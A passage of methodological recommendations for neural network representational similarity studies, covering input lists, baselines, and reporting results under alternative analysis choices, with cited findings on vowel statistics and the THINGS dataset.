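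- **Inputs.** The study should list its categories and give its rules for leaving inputs out. Khaous and Wisniewski found that four summary statistics of a set of vowels explained only about 10% of the variation in the lead, so a summary cannot replace the list.
- **Baselines.** Useful ones are the score with shuffled inputs, the score between untrained networks of the same architectures, and each layer's similarity to the raw inputs.
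- **Results under other reasonable choices.** Leutenegger ran 28 distinct analyses of the THINGS data. Five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. Any one of them, reported alone, would have hidden this disagreement.
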